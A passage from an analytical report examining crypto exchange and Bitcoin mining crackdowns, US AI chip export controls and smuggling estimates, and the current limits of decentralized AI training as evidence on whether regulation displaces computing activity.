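The ratio of decentralized to centralized trading can rise even when decentralized trading shrinks. Decentralized spot trading fell 9.8% in July 2026, to $176 billion, its lowest since September 2024, according to CoinDesk Data's *Exchange Review July 2026* (2026). The ratio still reached a record high in The Block's data that month because centralized trading had fallen even further.

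The centralized companies that regulators targeted have also survived. Binance handled 42.7% of spot trading on the ten largest centralized exchanges in the third quarter of 2026, up from 38.7% in the second, according to EconoTimes' *Binance's Q3 Spot Market Share Rose to 42.7%, CoinGecko Says* (2026).

### What stays central

Uniswap's pools would keep working if the company that developed them closed, so the exchange is decentralized in the sense used here. But many people reach the pools through the company's website. In 2021 the company removed about 100 tokens from the site, apparently because of regulatory pressure, although the pools for those tokens remained on the blockchain. OB1 used similar power over OpenBazaar when it left drug listings out of its search engine.

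Many trades also involve USDT or USDC, tokens that the companies Tether and Circle issue and can freeze. Regulators can restrict these tokens through the exchanges that list them. Under new European Union rules, several centralized exchanges stopped offering USDT trades to European customers around April 2025. *Does Regulation Bite at Gateways?* (2026) found that USDT trading fell by about 20% on the exchanges most exposed to the rules, relative to other exchanges. Worldwide, USDC's share of trading in the two tokens rose only from 17.7% to 18.2%. The study covers only centralized exchanges, so it does not show whether any Europeans switched to decentralized ones.

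Blockchains differ in how many parties run them. Thousands of computers around the world maintain Ethereum's main network. But that network carried only 13.6% of decentralized trading in September 2026, its smallest monthly share since 2018, according to CoinMarketCap's *Ethereum Price Stalls as DEX Trading Share Falls to Lowest Since 2018*. Trading had moved to Solana and to Robinhood Chain, a network created by an American brokerage.

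Coinbase and Binance also launched networks, called Base and BSC, which carry some of the decentralized trading that was supposed to replace the two companies. In one week of November 2026, three years after the SEC sued both companies, these networks carried $15.8 billion of the $52.4 billion traded on decentralized exchanges, or 30%, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Decentralized-Exchange Volume Rises 18.59% to $52.42 Billion* (2026). Coinbase has also run the system that puts Base's transactions in order, so regulators have a company to approach if they want to restrict trading there.

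Decentralized futures trading has become concentrated on Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain. It handled $62.6 billion in a week that November, more than three times as much as its rival Lighter, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Leads Perpetual DEX Trading With $62.581 Billion in Seven Days* (2026). In March 2025, a trader's manipulation of a small token threatened Hyperliquid with heavy losses. The small group that validated its transactions voted to end trading in that token and settled the open bets at a price that avoided the loss, as a centralized exchange could have done.

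## China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining: what happened to the machines

Bitcoin miners are harder to relocate than crypto traders, who can leave an exchange in minutes, because mining requires machines, buildings and a lot of electricity. China had nearly half of the world's Bitcoin mining when it banned it in 2021. Within months, much of the hardware was running in the United States and Kazakhstan, while a large minority apparently kept running illegally in China.

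### How mining works, and how it compares with AI training

Miners, rather than a central company, process Bitcoin payments in batches called blocks. To add a block to the public ledger, a miner must guess numbers until one makes a calculation called a hash come out below a target. The winner receives newly created bitcoins and the fees for that block's payments. The software adjusts the target so that someone wins about every ten minutes, however many machines take part. A miner who makes 1% of the world's guesses can therefore expect 1% of the income. Miners measure computing power in exahashes per second (EH/s), each equal to a billion billion guesses per second.

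Most Bitcoin miners use chips that can do only the mining calculation, and run thousands of them in warehouses or shipping containers where power is cheap. Training a leading AI model also takes many specialized chips, large buildings and a lot of electricity, whereas a file sharer in 2001 needed only a home computer. Publicly traded mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts to provide computing for AI and similar work, according to Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026).

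Bitcoin mining machines need to communicate much less than chips training an AI model. Each mining machine guesses on its own and needs only a short description of the current block, so an operator could split 10,000 machines among 100 sheds and get the same number of guesses. Chips training one model must repeatedly combine their results. For a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, sending one full set over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes almost four and a half hours. The mining ban is therefore better evidence about whether computing hardware can leave a country than about whether AI training could continue on scattered machines.

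### The crackdown

China's share of world mining was already falling before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 to about 46% in April 2021 (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*).

China's government announced the crackdown in May 2021 and left local authorities to enforce it. One region opened a platform where the public could report mining, then proposed tough penalties, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021). As provinces announced closures, some miners sold their machines and others sent them to Kazakhstan, a mining executive told The Information.

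Detailed national rules came only after most of the machines had stopped. On 24 September, the day China also banned all cryptocurrency transactions, the state planning commission published a notice it had issued with the central bank and nine other authorities. The notice prohibited new mining projects, citing energy use and carbon emissions, and added the ban to the government's assessment of how well local officials save energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). In November the commission said it would concentrate on industrial-scale mining and state-owned organizations, according to Ouyang's *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (2021), so small private operations were a lower priority.

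Enforcement later reached ordinary data centers. In June 2022, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told their operators to check their sites for mining and sign pledges not to take part in it. Companies that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and penalties on their credit records.

### How far computation fell, and why it recovered

Analysts infer the world's total mining computation from how often new blocks appear, so luck distorts the figure for any single day. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (Ju, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that total computation fell 51% between mid-May and the start of July. *SoK* (2022), a survey of blockchain decentralization, reports a 65% fall in one month, from 197 to 68 EH/s, but this probably compares an unusually lucky day with an unlucky one.

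In mid-October the Bitcoin network's total computing power was still about 15% below its peak, according to *The Great Mining Migration* (2021), on DSHR's Blog. It had almost recovered by 21 December, about seven months after the crackdown began, and reached a new record in February 2022. The network might have grown during those months without the ban, so even after recovering it may have been smaller than it would otherwise have been.

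Bitcoin's payment system encouraged the recovery. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) points out that the total reward does not depend on how much mining takes place, so when some miners stop, the others earn more. In 2021 the network paid out about 900 new bitcoins a day, so a miner with 1% of the computation could expect nine. If 44% of the world's computation disappeared, the same machines would make up 1.79% of the remainder and earn about 16 bitcoins a day once the software had adjusted the target. The ban therefore gave miners elsewhere a reason to plug in more machines, including those that Chinese miners were selling.

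### Did mining in China really fall to zero?

The best-known figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which put China's share of global Bitcoin mining at 44% (70.9 EH/s) in May 2021 and 34.3% in June. The reported share was zero in July and August, then 22.3% in September. CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) noted this drop and rebound with some suspicion.

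The Cambridge researchers estimated each country's share of the world's Bitcoin mining using data from four mining pools, groups whose members combine their computation and split the rewards. The pools (BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry) provided the locations from which their members appeared to connect. The estimates are accurate only if those locations are real. Some miners disguise their location, and the ban gave Chinese miners a strong new reason to do so.

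The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) acknowledges that China could hardly have gone from nothing to 30.5 EH/s in one month, since finding or building hidden sites on that scale takes time. The paper considers it more likely that many miners kept operating over the summer while appearing to be abroad, and later became less cautious.

The center's figures support this. Its US figures imply a world total of about 121 EH/s in August, and its Chinese figures imply about 137 EH/s in September. That is a rise of only 16 EH/s, while China's reported computation rose by 30.5, so reported mining in the rest of the world must have fallen by about 14.5 EH/s even though relocated machines were still being switched on there. More likely, machines already running in China had stopped showing up in other countries' figures. Ireland and Germany, where the researchers knew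 of no significant mining, together had 9.2% of the reported world total in August but only 5% by January.

The reported figure of zero for China was probably close to the truth at first. Disguising a machine's location does not change the world total, and that total fell by slightly more than the whole share China had in May. So nearly all Chinese machines must have been off at the lowest point, around the end of June. Some probably restarted in China over the summer, while the data still put the country at zero.

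### Where the machines went

The first three columns of the table use Cambridge data. The last column uses estimates from Hashrate Index, a mining data service, which combines pool data with information on machine sales and the software that machines run. Small differences between the two series mean little.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% (reported) | 21.1% | 12.2% |
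| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

Trucks carried machines across the border into Kazakhstan, where even small mining companies received many calls from owners looking for somewhere to plug them in, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023). The computing power used for mining there peaked at 27.3 EH/s in October 2021. Then the electricity supply began to fail, and the government raised taxes on mining and started closing unregistered sites. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan had fallen to eleventh place in Bitcoin mining, and some of the machines had probably been moved again.

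The United States gained the most, rising from 26.2 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022, but not all of the increase came from China. American mining had already been growing faster than the world total. The executive who spoke to The Information planned to add 100,000 machines in North America within a year, or about 10 EH/s. Nobody tracked individual machines, so it is unclear how much of the American growth came from machines moved from China and how much from new ones.

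How much of the hardware left China is also uncertain. If the September figure is right, mining there had fallen to 43% of its May level, so the other 57% had moved, changed hands or stopped. That only barely supports the usual account that most of the hardware went abroad. By January, mining in China had recovered to about 40 EH/s, 56% of its May level.

Rauchs, in *Geographic shift* (2021), welcomed the spread of mining across more countries as good for Bitcoin's security. But Ju and colleagues found that block production became more concentrated. They measured this using entropy, which is higher when producers share the work more evenly. Before the ban, Bitcoin's entropy was 3.69 bits, equivalent to about 13 producers of equal size. The ban reduced it by 0.21 bits relative to Ethereum, to the equivalent of about 11 producers, and the effect lasted more than 180 days.

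Both results can be true, since a few large operators can have sites in many countries. Ju and colleagues argue that only the largest could afford to ship specialized machines abroad and wait months to restart them. Ethereum's miners mostly used graphics chips, which are easier to resell or repurpose, and Ethereum's block production barely changed. This difference in hardware would matter for AI, which also relies mainly on graphics chips.

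The comparison cannot establish that the type of chip made the difference, because Ethereum also had much less of its mining in China. Ju and colleagues try to adjust for this, but two blockchains are too few for any statistical adjustment to separate the effect of the chips from the effect of having more machines in China. Many of the producers they counted were mining pools, so the figures do not measure who owned the machines.

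### Mining in China in 2025 and 2026

Bitcoin mining has continued in China for more than five years since the ban. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put the country's hashrate at 145 EH/s in late 2025, or 14.1% of the world total.

In December 2025, officials inspected mines in Xinjiang, in far western China. The head of a Chinese chip company said that 100 EH/s of computing power had disappeared from the network in a day and that at least 400,000 machines had shut down. Industry sources supported the 100 EH/s estimate, according to *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025).

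The lasting effect was much smaller. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) found that two pools serving mainly North American miners lost about 200 EH/s at the same time, when cold weather led to power cuts for miners in parts of the United States. Pools with Chinese origins lost about 100 EH/s in total but recovered all but about 20 EH/s within days. Philpot's update for the first quarter of 2026 also shows China down by 20 EH/s, to 125 EH/s. By the third quarter, China had fallen to 115 EH/s, partly because Bitcoin's price had dropped and miners in most countries were switching off older machines.

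China now does more Bitcoin computation than it did in May 2021, though its share of the world total has fallen from 44% to about 12%. It may be using fewer machines than it did then, if they are faster. The claim about Xinjiang implies that each machine made 250 trillion guesses per second, compared with 100 trillion for the ones the North American executive was buying in 2021.

Cambridge's researchers described the mining that survived the ban as scattered and small. Some of it must have grown since, because the 20 EH/s lost in December would be 80,000 machines at 250 trillion guesses per second each. According to TheEnergyMag, the authorities had tolerated mines in remote parts of Xinjiang as long as they kept a low profile, until people began boasting about them on social media. Mining in China therefore survives partly because officials allow it, much as the guarantee markets survive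 because Telegram allows them.

### What if every major state had banned mining?

Chinese miners could obey the ban and stay in business by sending their machines abroad. To see how much this option matters, suppose the network pays miners $10 million a day in total, and a machine costs $10 a day to own and run. Miners will add machines until each one earns only what it costs, which happens at one million machines.

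If one country bans mining and moving abroad raises the average cost to $11 a day per machine, the total settles at about 909,000 machines. If every country enforces a ban, nearly all the machines still running are hidden. If each of these costs $40 a day, including the risk of fines and confiscation, the total falls to 250,000. In this example, a joint ban cuts mining by 75%, compared with 9% for a ban in one country.

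In the model, mining never stops completely as long as bitcoins are worth something, because each miner who quits leaves more for the rest. But the price might fall. According to *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans*, computation would recover only if a ban did not permanently lower the price. A joint ban would be more likely to do so, since a network with less computation is cheaper to attack. If the price halved, the number of machines in the example would halve again, to 125,000.

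China's experience is a poor guide to how many miners would hide if they had nowhere to go, because in 2021 those most determined to continue could leave the country. If they couldn't have left, more of them might have mined in secret. Others would probably have scrapped their machines, which are useless for anything else.

Every government that joined such a ban would also increase the reward for staying out. A small country could have earned a great deal from the displaced machines it had room for, though it could not easily have taken them all. Kazakhstan ran short of power with less than a fifth of the world's mining. Governments might also ban mining for everyone but themselves. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, yet its estimated computation rose from 5 to 6 EH/s between March and June. Philpot cites a specialist on the country who says the state runs most of the machines.

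## Controls on AI chips since 2022: where the pressure went

The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. China's ban on Bitcoin mining targeted miners inside the country, but the US controls come from a foreign government and limit the supply of hardware. Chinese companies remain free to train AI models at home if they can get the computing power. They have kept training models using chips designed to fit the rules, smuggled chips, data centers rented abroad, Chinese-made chips and more efficient methods. In each case, the work stayed in data centers run by an operator.

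### What the United States restricted

Earlier controls had covered chipmaking equipment or particular companies, such as the Chinese company Huawei. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, restricted a whole class of chips, those that were both very powerful and very fast at exchanging data with each other. These included the H100, then the leading chip for training AI models, from the American company Nvidia.

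Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. Chinese companies could buy it for nearly seven months, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection-speed test, so a chip could be restricted for its computing power alone. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 to fit the new limits. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the United States restricted those too.

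American policy then changed direction several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a license to sell the H20 to China |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction, but China then restricts H20 imports itself |
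| January 2026 | It starts to review sales of the H200, a stronger chip, case by case instead of presuming refusal |
| November 2026 | It restricts the use of chips in other countries by Chinese companies |

The January 2026 change could have allowed exports of up to one million chips, mostly H200s, according to the Institute for Progress (2026). That many chips would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips the institute expected China to make that year.

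The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers now need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

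The rule adds up the computing power of data centers networked to work as one, so a cloud company cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a large cluster among connected sites. Data centers that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a license.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster does not list the case-by-case policy on H200s among the changes, so that policy apparently still stands.

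### How many chips were smuggled

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At that median, smuggled chips would account for about 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, though the share could be as low as 1% or as high as 40%.

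Epoch AI's newer estimate of chips smuggled into China runs through the end of 2025 and measures computing power in H100-equivalents, because a newer chip can do the work of several older ones. One method started with the chips that indictments and news investigations described as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, which gave 530,000. A second method multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the amount each was likely to sell, which gave 700,000.

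The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The two methods support each other less than their similar results suggest, because both rely on news reports and share some cases. The estimate also depends heavily on how much smuggling investigators are assumed to find. Assuming they find 10% gives a total eight times as high as assuming they find 80%.

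| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 H100-equivalents | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

Some estimates fall outside these ranges or near their edges. Two former Biden administration officials thought China had only about 25,000 restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. At the high end, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so that much power could run about a million of them. Unlike the other estimates, this one also covers most of 2026.

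Nanos and colleagues, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, support their figure partly with trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. Much of this gap exists only because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first. The category also includes ordinary servers, but the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers.

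Individually documented shipments are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million in trade records for 2023 to 2025, and 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities over about six months. It says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

The controls gave buyers a strong reason to use the gray market. China's $18 billion of H20s provided about 220,000 H100-equivalents, at $82,000 each. The hardware in the largest American smuggling case had a list price of about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. Gray-market buyers may have paid up to twice the list price, but even that would be less than half the cost of the same computing power in legal H20s. The H20's fast memory does make it better at running finished models than this comparison implies. The Financial Times found that smugglers sold more than $1 billion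 worth of AI chips in China between April and July 2025, while the H20 restriction was in force. Demand for smuggled chips seems to have fallen when the United States lifted the restriction.

Prosecutors have begun to bring large cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, most of which allegedly went to China. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Of the eleven people charged in four American cases, two have pleaded guilty, according to Faisal's *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). Most of the other allegations remain unproven. Epoch AI's figures end in 2025, so it is too early to tell whether these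 cases have reduced smuggling.

### Renting computing power abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent restricted chips legally if the chips stayed in another country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called this a "path of least resistance". Large data centers in Malaysia became a key source of computing for China's leading AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

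There is no good estimate of the total. The best indication is the cloud business that stopped when the rule changed. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of it that companies delayed or canceled in roughly the first two weeks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would rent about 140,000 H100s for five years at $2 an hour each, but the contracts probably covered a mixture of chips and services, so this gives only a sense of scale. It is also unclear how much of the rented computing power was used to train new models rather than run finished ones.

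The rule had effects before its February deadline. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, and banks paused loans for related projects. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, according to Nanos and colleagues. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to do more training at home and run finished models overseas. Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

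### Chinese chips and more efficient training

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose to 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) reproduces the underlying figures from the market research company IDC. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips to China in the half-year, down 44% from a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up 86%. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 chips and Huawei's rose by about 265,000, so Huawei replaced about half of the lost units.

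Chip counts overstate how much computing power Huawei replaced, because its chips are weaker than Nvidia's best. Huawei compensates by connecting more of them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a system of 384 Huawei chips, each about a third as powerful as one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The comparable Nvidia system has 72 chips, so Huawei's has 5.3 times as many chips and about 1.8 times the computing power.

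Not all of Huawei's hardware is entirely Chinese-made. The Institute for Progress reports that Huawei obtained more than two million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of the controls. That stockpile may help explain why Huawei's shipments look high compared with the institute's forecast, which implied that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of about 250,000 H200s in all of 2026. The forecast may also have been too low.

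Chinese developers have also found ways to train with less computing power. DeepSeek, the best-known example, said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a small cluster for a leading model. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each piece of text, so each step takes far less computation. DeepSeek also arranged the work so that chips could keep computing while data traveled over the H800's slower connections.

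Allen told a congressional committee that DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide any use of H100s, since admitting it would mean confessing to breaking American law. Large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024, according to his industry sources. Even if DeepSeek's account is accurate, the controls may not fully explain its methods. Developers everywhere save money by training more efficiently, and those with more chips can use the same methods to train larger models.

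### Did any developer turn to decentralized training?

None of these accounts describes a Chinese developer responding to the controls by training on volunteers' computers or over the open internet. The accounts are mostly based on counts of chips and contracts, so a small project could be missing from them. But the responses they do describe account for a great deal of computing power, and all of them involved moving work to other data centers or suppliers.

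The supply of chips became somewhat more fragmented. In 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips in China, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. But two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 89% of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company whose data centers reportedly contain tens of thousands fewer Nvidia chips than it imported. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips reached China. Large schemes also attract more attention from investigators, so the real market may be less concentrated than the list.

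Chinese chipmaking is concentrated too. Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon made 95% of the non-GPU AI chips sold in China. The hydra claim therefore fits these events only in its weakest sense, that several suppliers replaced one.

A likely reason is that American officials can't raid a data center in China. Selling restricted chips is not illegal there, so a buyer who has received them can run them together in one building without fear of a shutdown. In the earlier example, even if smuggling doubled the centralized design's running cost from 10 to 20, the operator would decentralize only if the yearly risk of a shutdown passed 7%, and the controls do little to create that risk inside China.

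The overseas data centers are more vulnerable because the United States can cut off their supply of new chips. But a Chinese developer that loses access to one can go back to using data centers in China. This makes the chip controls weak evidence about what developers would do if their own government, or every major government at once, closed large data centers.

### Did the controls slow China down?

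Supporters argue that the controls have deprived China of computing power and time. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the loss of computing power was large. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's, then China had about 9% of the world total at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips but not computing power rented abroad. A year later, the leading Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot had more money than they could find computing power to spend it on, according to *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026).

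Chinese chips have also been slow to replace Nvidia's for training. According to CNAS, the hardware was known for 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, and only two of those were trained on Chinese chips. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese companies had more than half of the domestic AI chip market by July 2026, but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models.

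Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. As early as September 2023, *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) argued that the controls were clearly failing, and pointed to Huawei's progress. Huawei's growth since then supports part of the critics' argument, because Chinese companies had less reason to accept weaker chips when they could buy Nvidia's best.

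China's government wants domestic chips whatever the United States does. It restricted imports of the H20 just after the United States had allowed them again, so Chinese policy caused some of Nvidia's lost sales. The US controls may have started or accelerated China's drive to make its own chips, but the Institute for Security and Technology found no sign that the decision to allow more chip sales was changing that drive.

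The critics' other main evidence is the quality of Chinese models. Most of the leading ones are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far they trail by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

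The lag has shrunk when measured at each model's release, from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Critics can reasonably ask what the controls have achieved if Chinese developers are so close behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, capable of much of the programming work that made Anthropic's models commercially successful.

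It is still hard to judge the controls by a three-month lag. Raschka compared only public models, and closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. When progress speeds up, a three-month lag also means a larger difference in ability. Developers who are behind can learn from published methods and from the output of stronger models, so catching up takes less computing power than leading. A good score shows that a company could train one strong model, but it is weak evidence of how many customers the company has the chips to serve.

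Access to chips is not the only thing that matters. Amazon can buy any chip that Nvidia sells, but its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed models. Chinese developers came closer with fewer chips, though they might have caught up if they had had more.

The November 2026 rule may provide better evidence, because it could remove a large source of computing power within a few months. If the supporters are right, the lag should grow during 2027, unless Chinese developers can replace the rented chips with Huawei's or with H200s that the United States agrees to sell them.

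## What decentralized AI training can do today

The limits of decentralized training help explain why Chinese developers apparently did not turn to it in response to the chip controls. Outside contributors have trained language models together over the internet, and the best of these models roughly matches a leading open model from 2023. But the largest runs used about a thousandth as much computation as the biggest commercial models of 2025, and each run depended on a company.

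### Distributed and decentralized training

Distributed and decentralized training both mean training one model on machines in different places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes them by who coordinates the work. In distributed training, one organization coordinates several distant sites. Its example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in more than one data center. In decentralized training, many parties contribute the hardware and no central organization coordinates them. The paper's example here is INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect and outside contributors trained on machines on different continents.

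Large companies use distributed training mainly because training needs so much electricity. The biggest training runs of 2025 needed well over 100 megawatts, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to obtain in one place. Google trained Gemini at several sites, on groups of 4,096 chips, according to *multicluster training*. By November 2026, limits on power and cooling were pushing clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips beyond single data centers (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*). These runs are still centralized, because one company controls all the sites and can stop the training.

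### Why training normally needs one site

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, predict what comes next at each point, and calculate how to change every parameter to improve the predictions. The simplest way to divide the work is to give each machine a full copy of the model and part of the batch. The machines then average the changes they calculated and update every copy before the next step.

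This averaging moves a lot of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters, as an example. At 32 bits per parameter, one set of changes is about 21 trillion bits. Sending one set and receiving another takes about eight days at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed. V3's training took about 235,000 steps, so the communication alone would last about 5,000 years.

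In a data center, the links between servers carry tens of gigabytes per second, more than a thousand times as much as the home line, and the links inside a server are faster still. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a second reason to keep the machines together. Every machine has to finish a step before any can start the next, so a single failure stops them all. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta could replace a broken machine and restart from a saved copy. But over the internet, contributors' machines differ in speed and can disconnect without warning, so a conventional run would spend much of its time waiting and restarting.

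### How to communicate less

The best-known solution is DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. Each machine trains its own copy of the model for many "inner steps" without contacting the others. The machines then combine their total changes in an "outer step". Suppose three machines start with a parameter at 2.0 and reach 1.7, 1.9 and 1.5 after 500 inner steps. In the simplest version, they average their changes and all restart from 1.7.

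DiLoCo's developers found only a small loss of quality with up to 500 inner steps. Machines can also send less precise numbers, for instance with 4 bits each instead of 32. Applied to Epoch AI's example, the two methods have this effect:

| How the machines share changes | Number of exchanges | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step, 32-bit numbers | 235,000 | 8 days | about 5,000 years |
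| After every 500 steps, 32-bit numbers | 470 | 8 days | about 10 years |
| After every 500 steps, 4-bit numbers | 470 | 1 day | about 15 months |

A real training run has reduced communication by about this much using a different method. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that the company Covenant AI trained with outside contributors. The machines combined their changes every 30 steps. For each group of 4,096 parameters, a machine sent only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for the size of each and 12 bits for its position. This took 896 bits instead of 131,072, or 146 times less data. Communicating a thirtieth as often and sending 146 times less each time cuts the total by a factor of about 4,400, compared with 4,000 for the last row of the table.

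Each machine sends only a minority of its changes, and losing the rest permanently would harm the model. It therefore keeps a record of what it did not send and adds most of it to its next set of changes, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually becomes large enough to send. A later version of DiLoCo also exchanges some parameters while the machines continue training, which keeps much of the remaining delay from holding up training.

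With these methods, copies that train separately drift apart, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one machine or cluster to eight had the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. It extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a centralized run of the same quality, assuming that every eightfold increase in participants multiplies the computation needed by another 1.5. The estimate is only a rough guess, since Covenant-72B never combined more than 20 copies at once.

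### How to split a model between machines

With DiLoCo, every participant has to hold the whole model. Each contributor to Covenant-72B therefore needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, a setup normally found in data centers.

The alternative is to split the model itself. Language models process text through a series of layers, so one machine can run the first few layers and pass its results to a machine that runs the next few. Corrections travel back through the machines in reverse order. The startup Pluralis Research divided its 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B, into seven stages.

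The machines now have to exchange intermediate results for every piece of text. In Pluralis-8B, one passage produced 4,096 × 5,120 numbers at each boundary between stages, or 671 million bits at full precision, which would take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis designed the layers so that machines could send exactly the same results using a hundredth as many numbers, which cuts the time to about 0.03 seconds. Several machines ran copies of each stage, and every 20 steps they averaged a random 5% of their parameters in the background.

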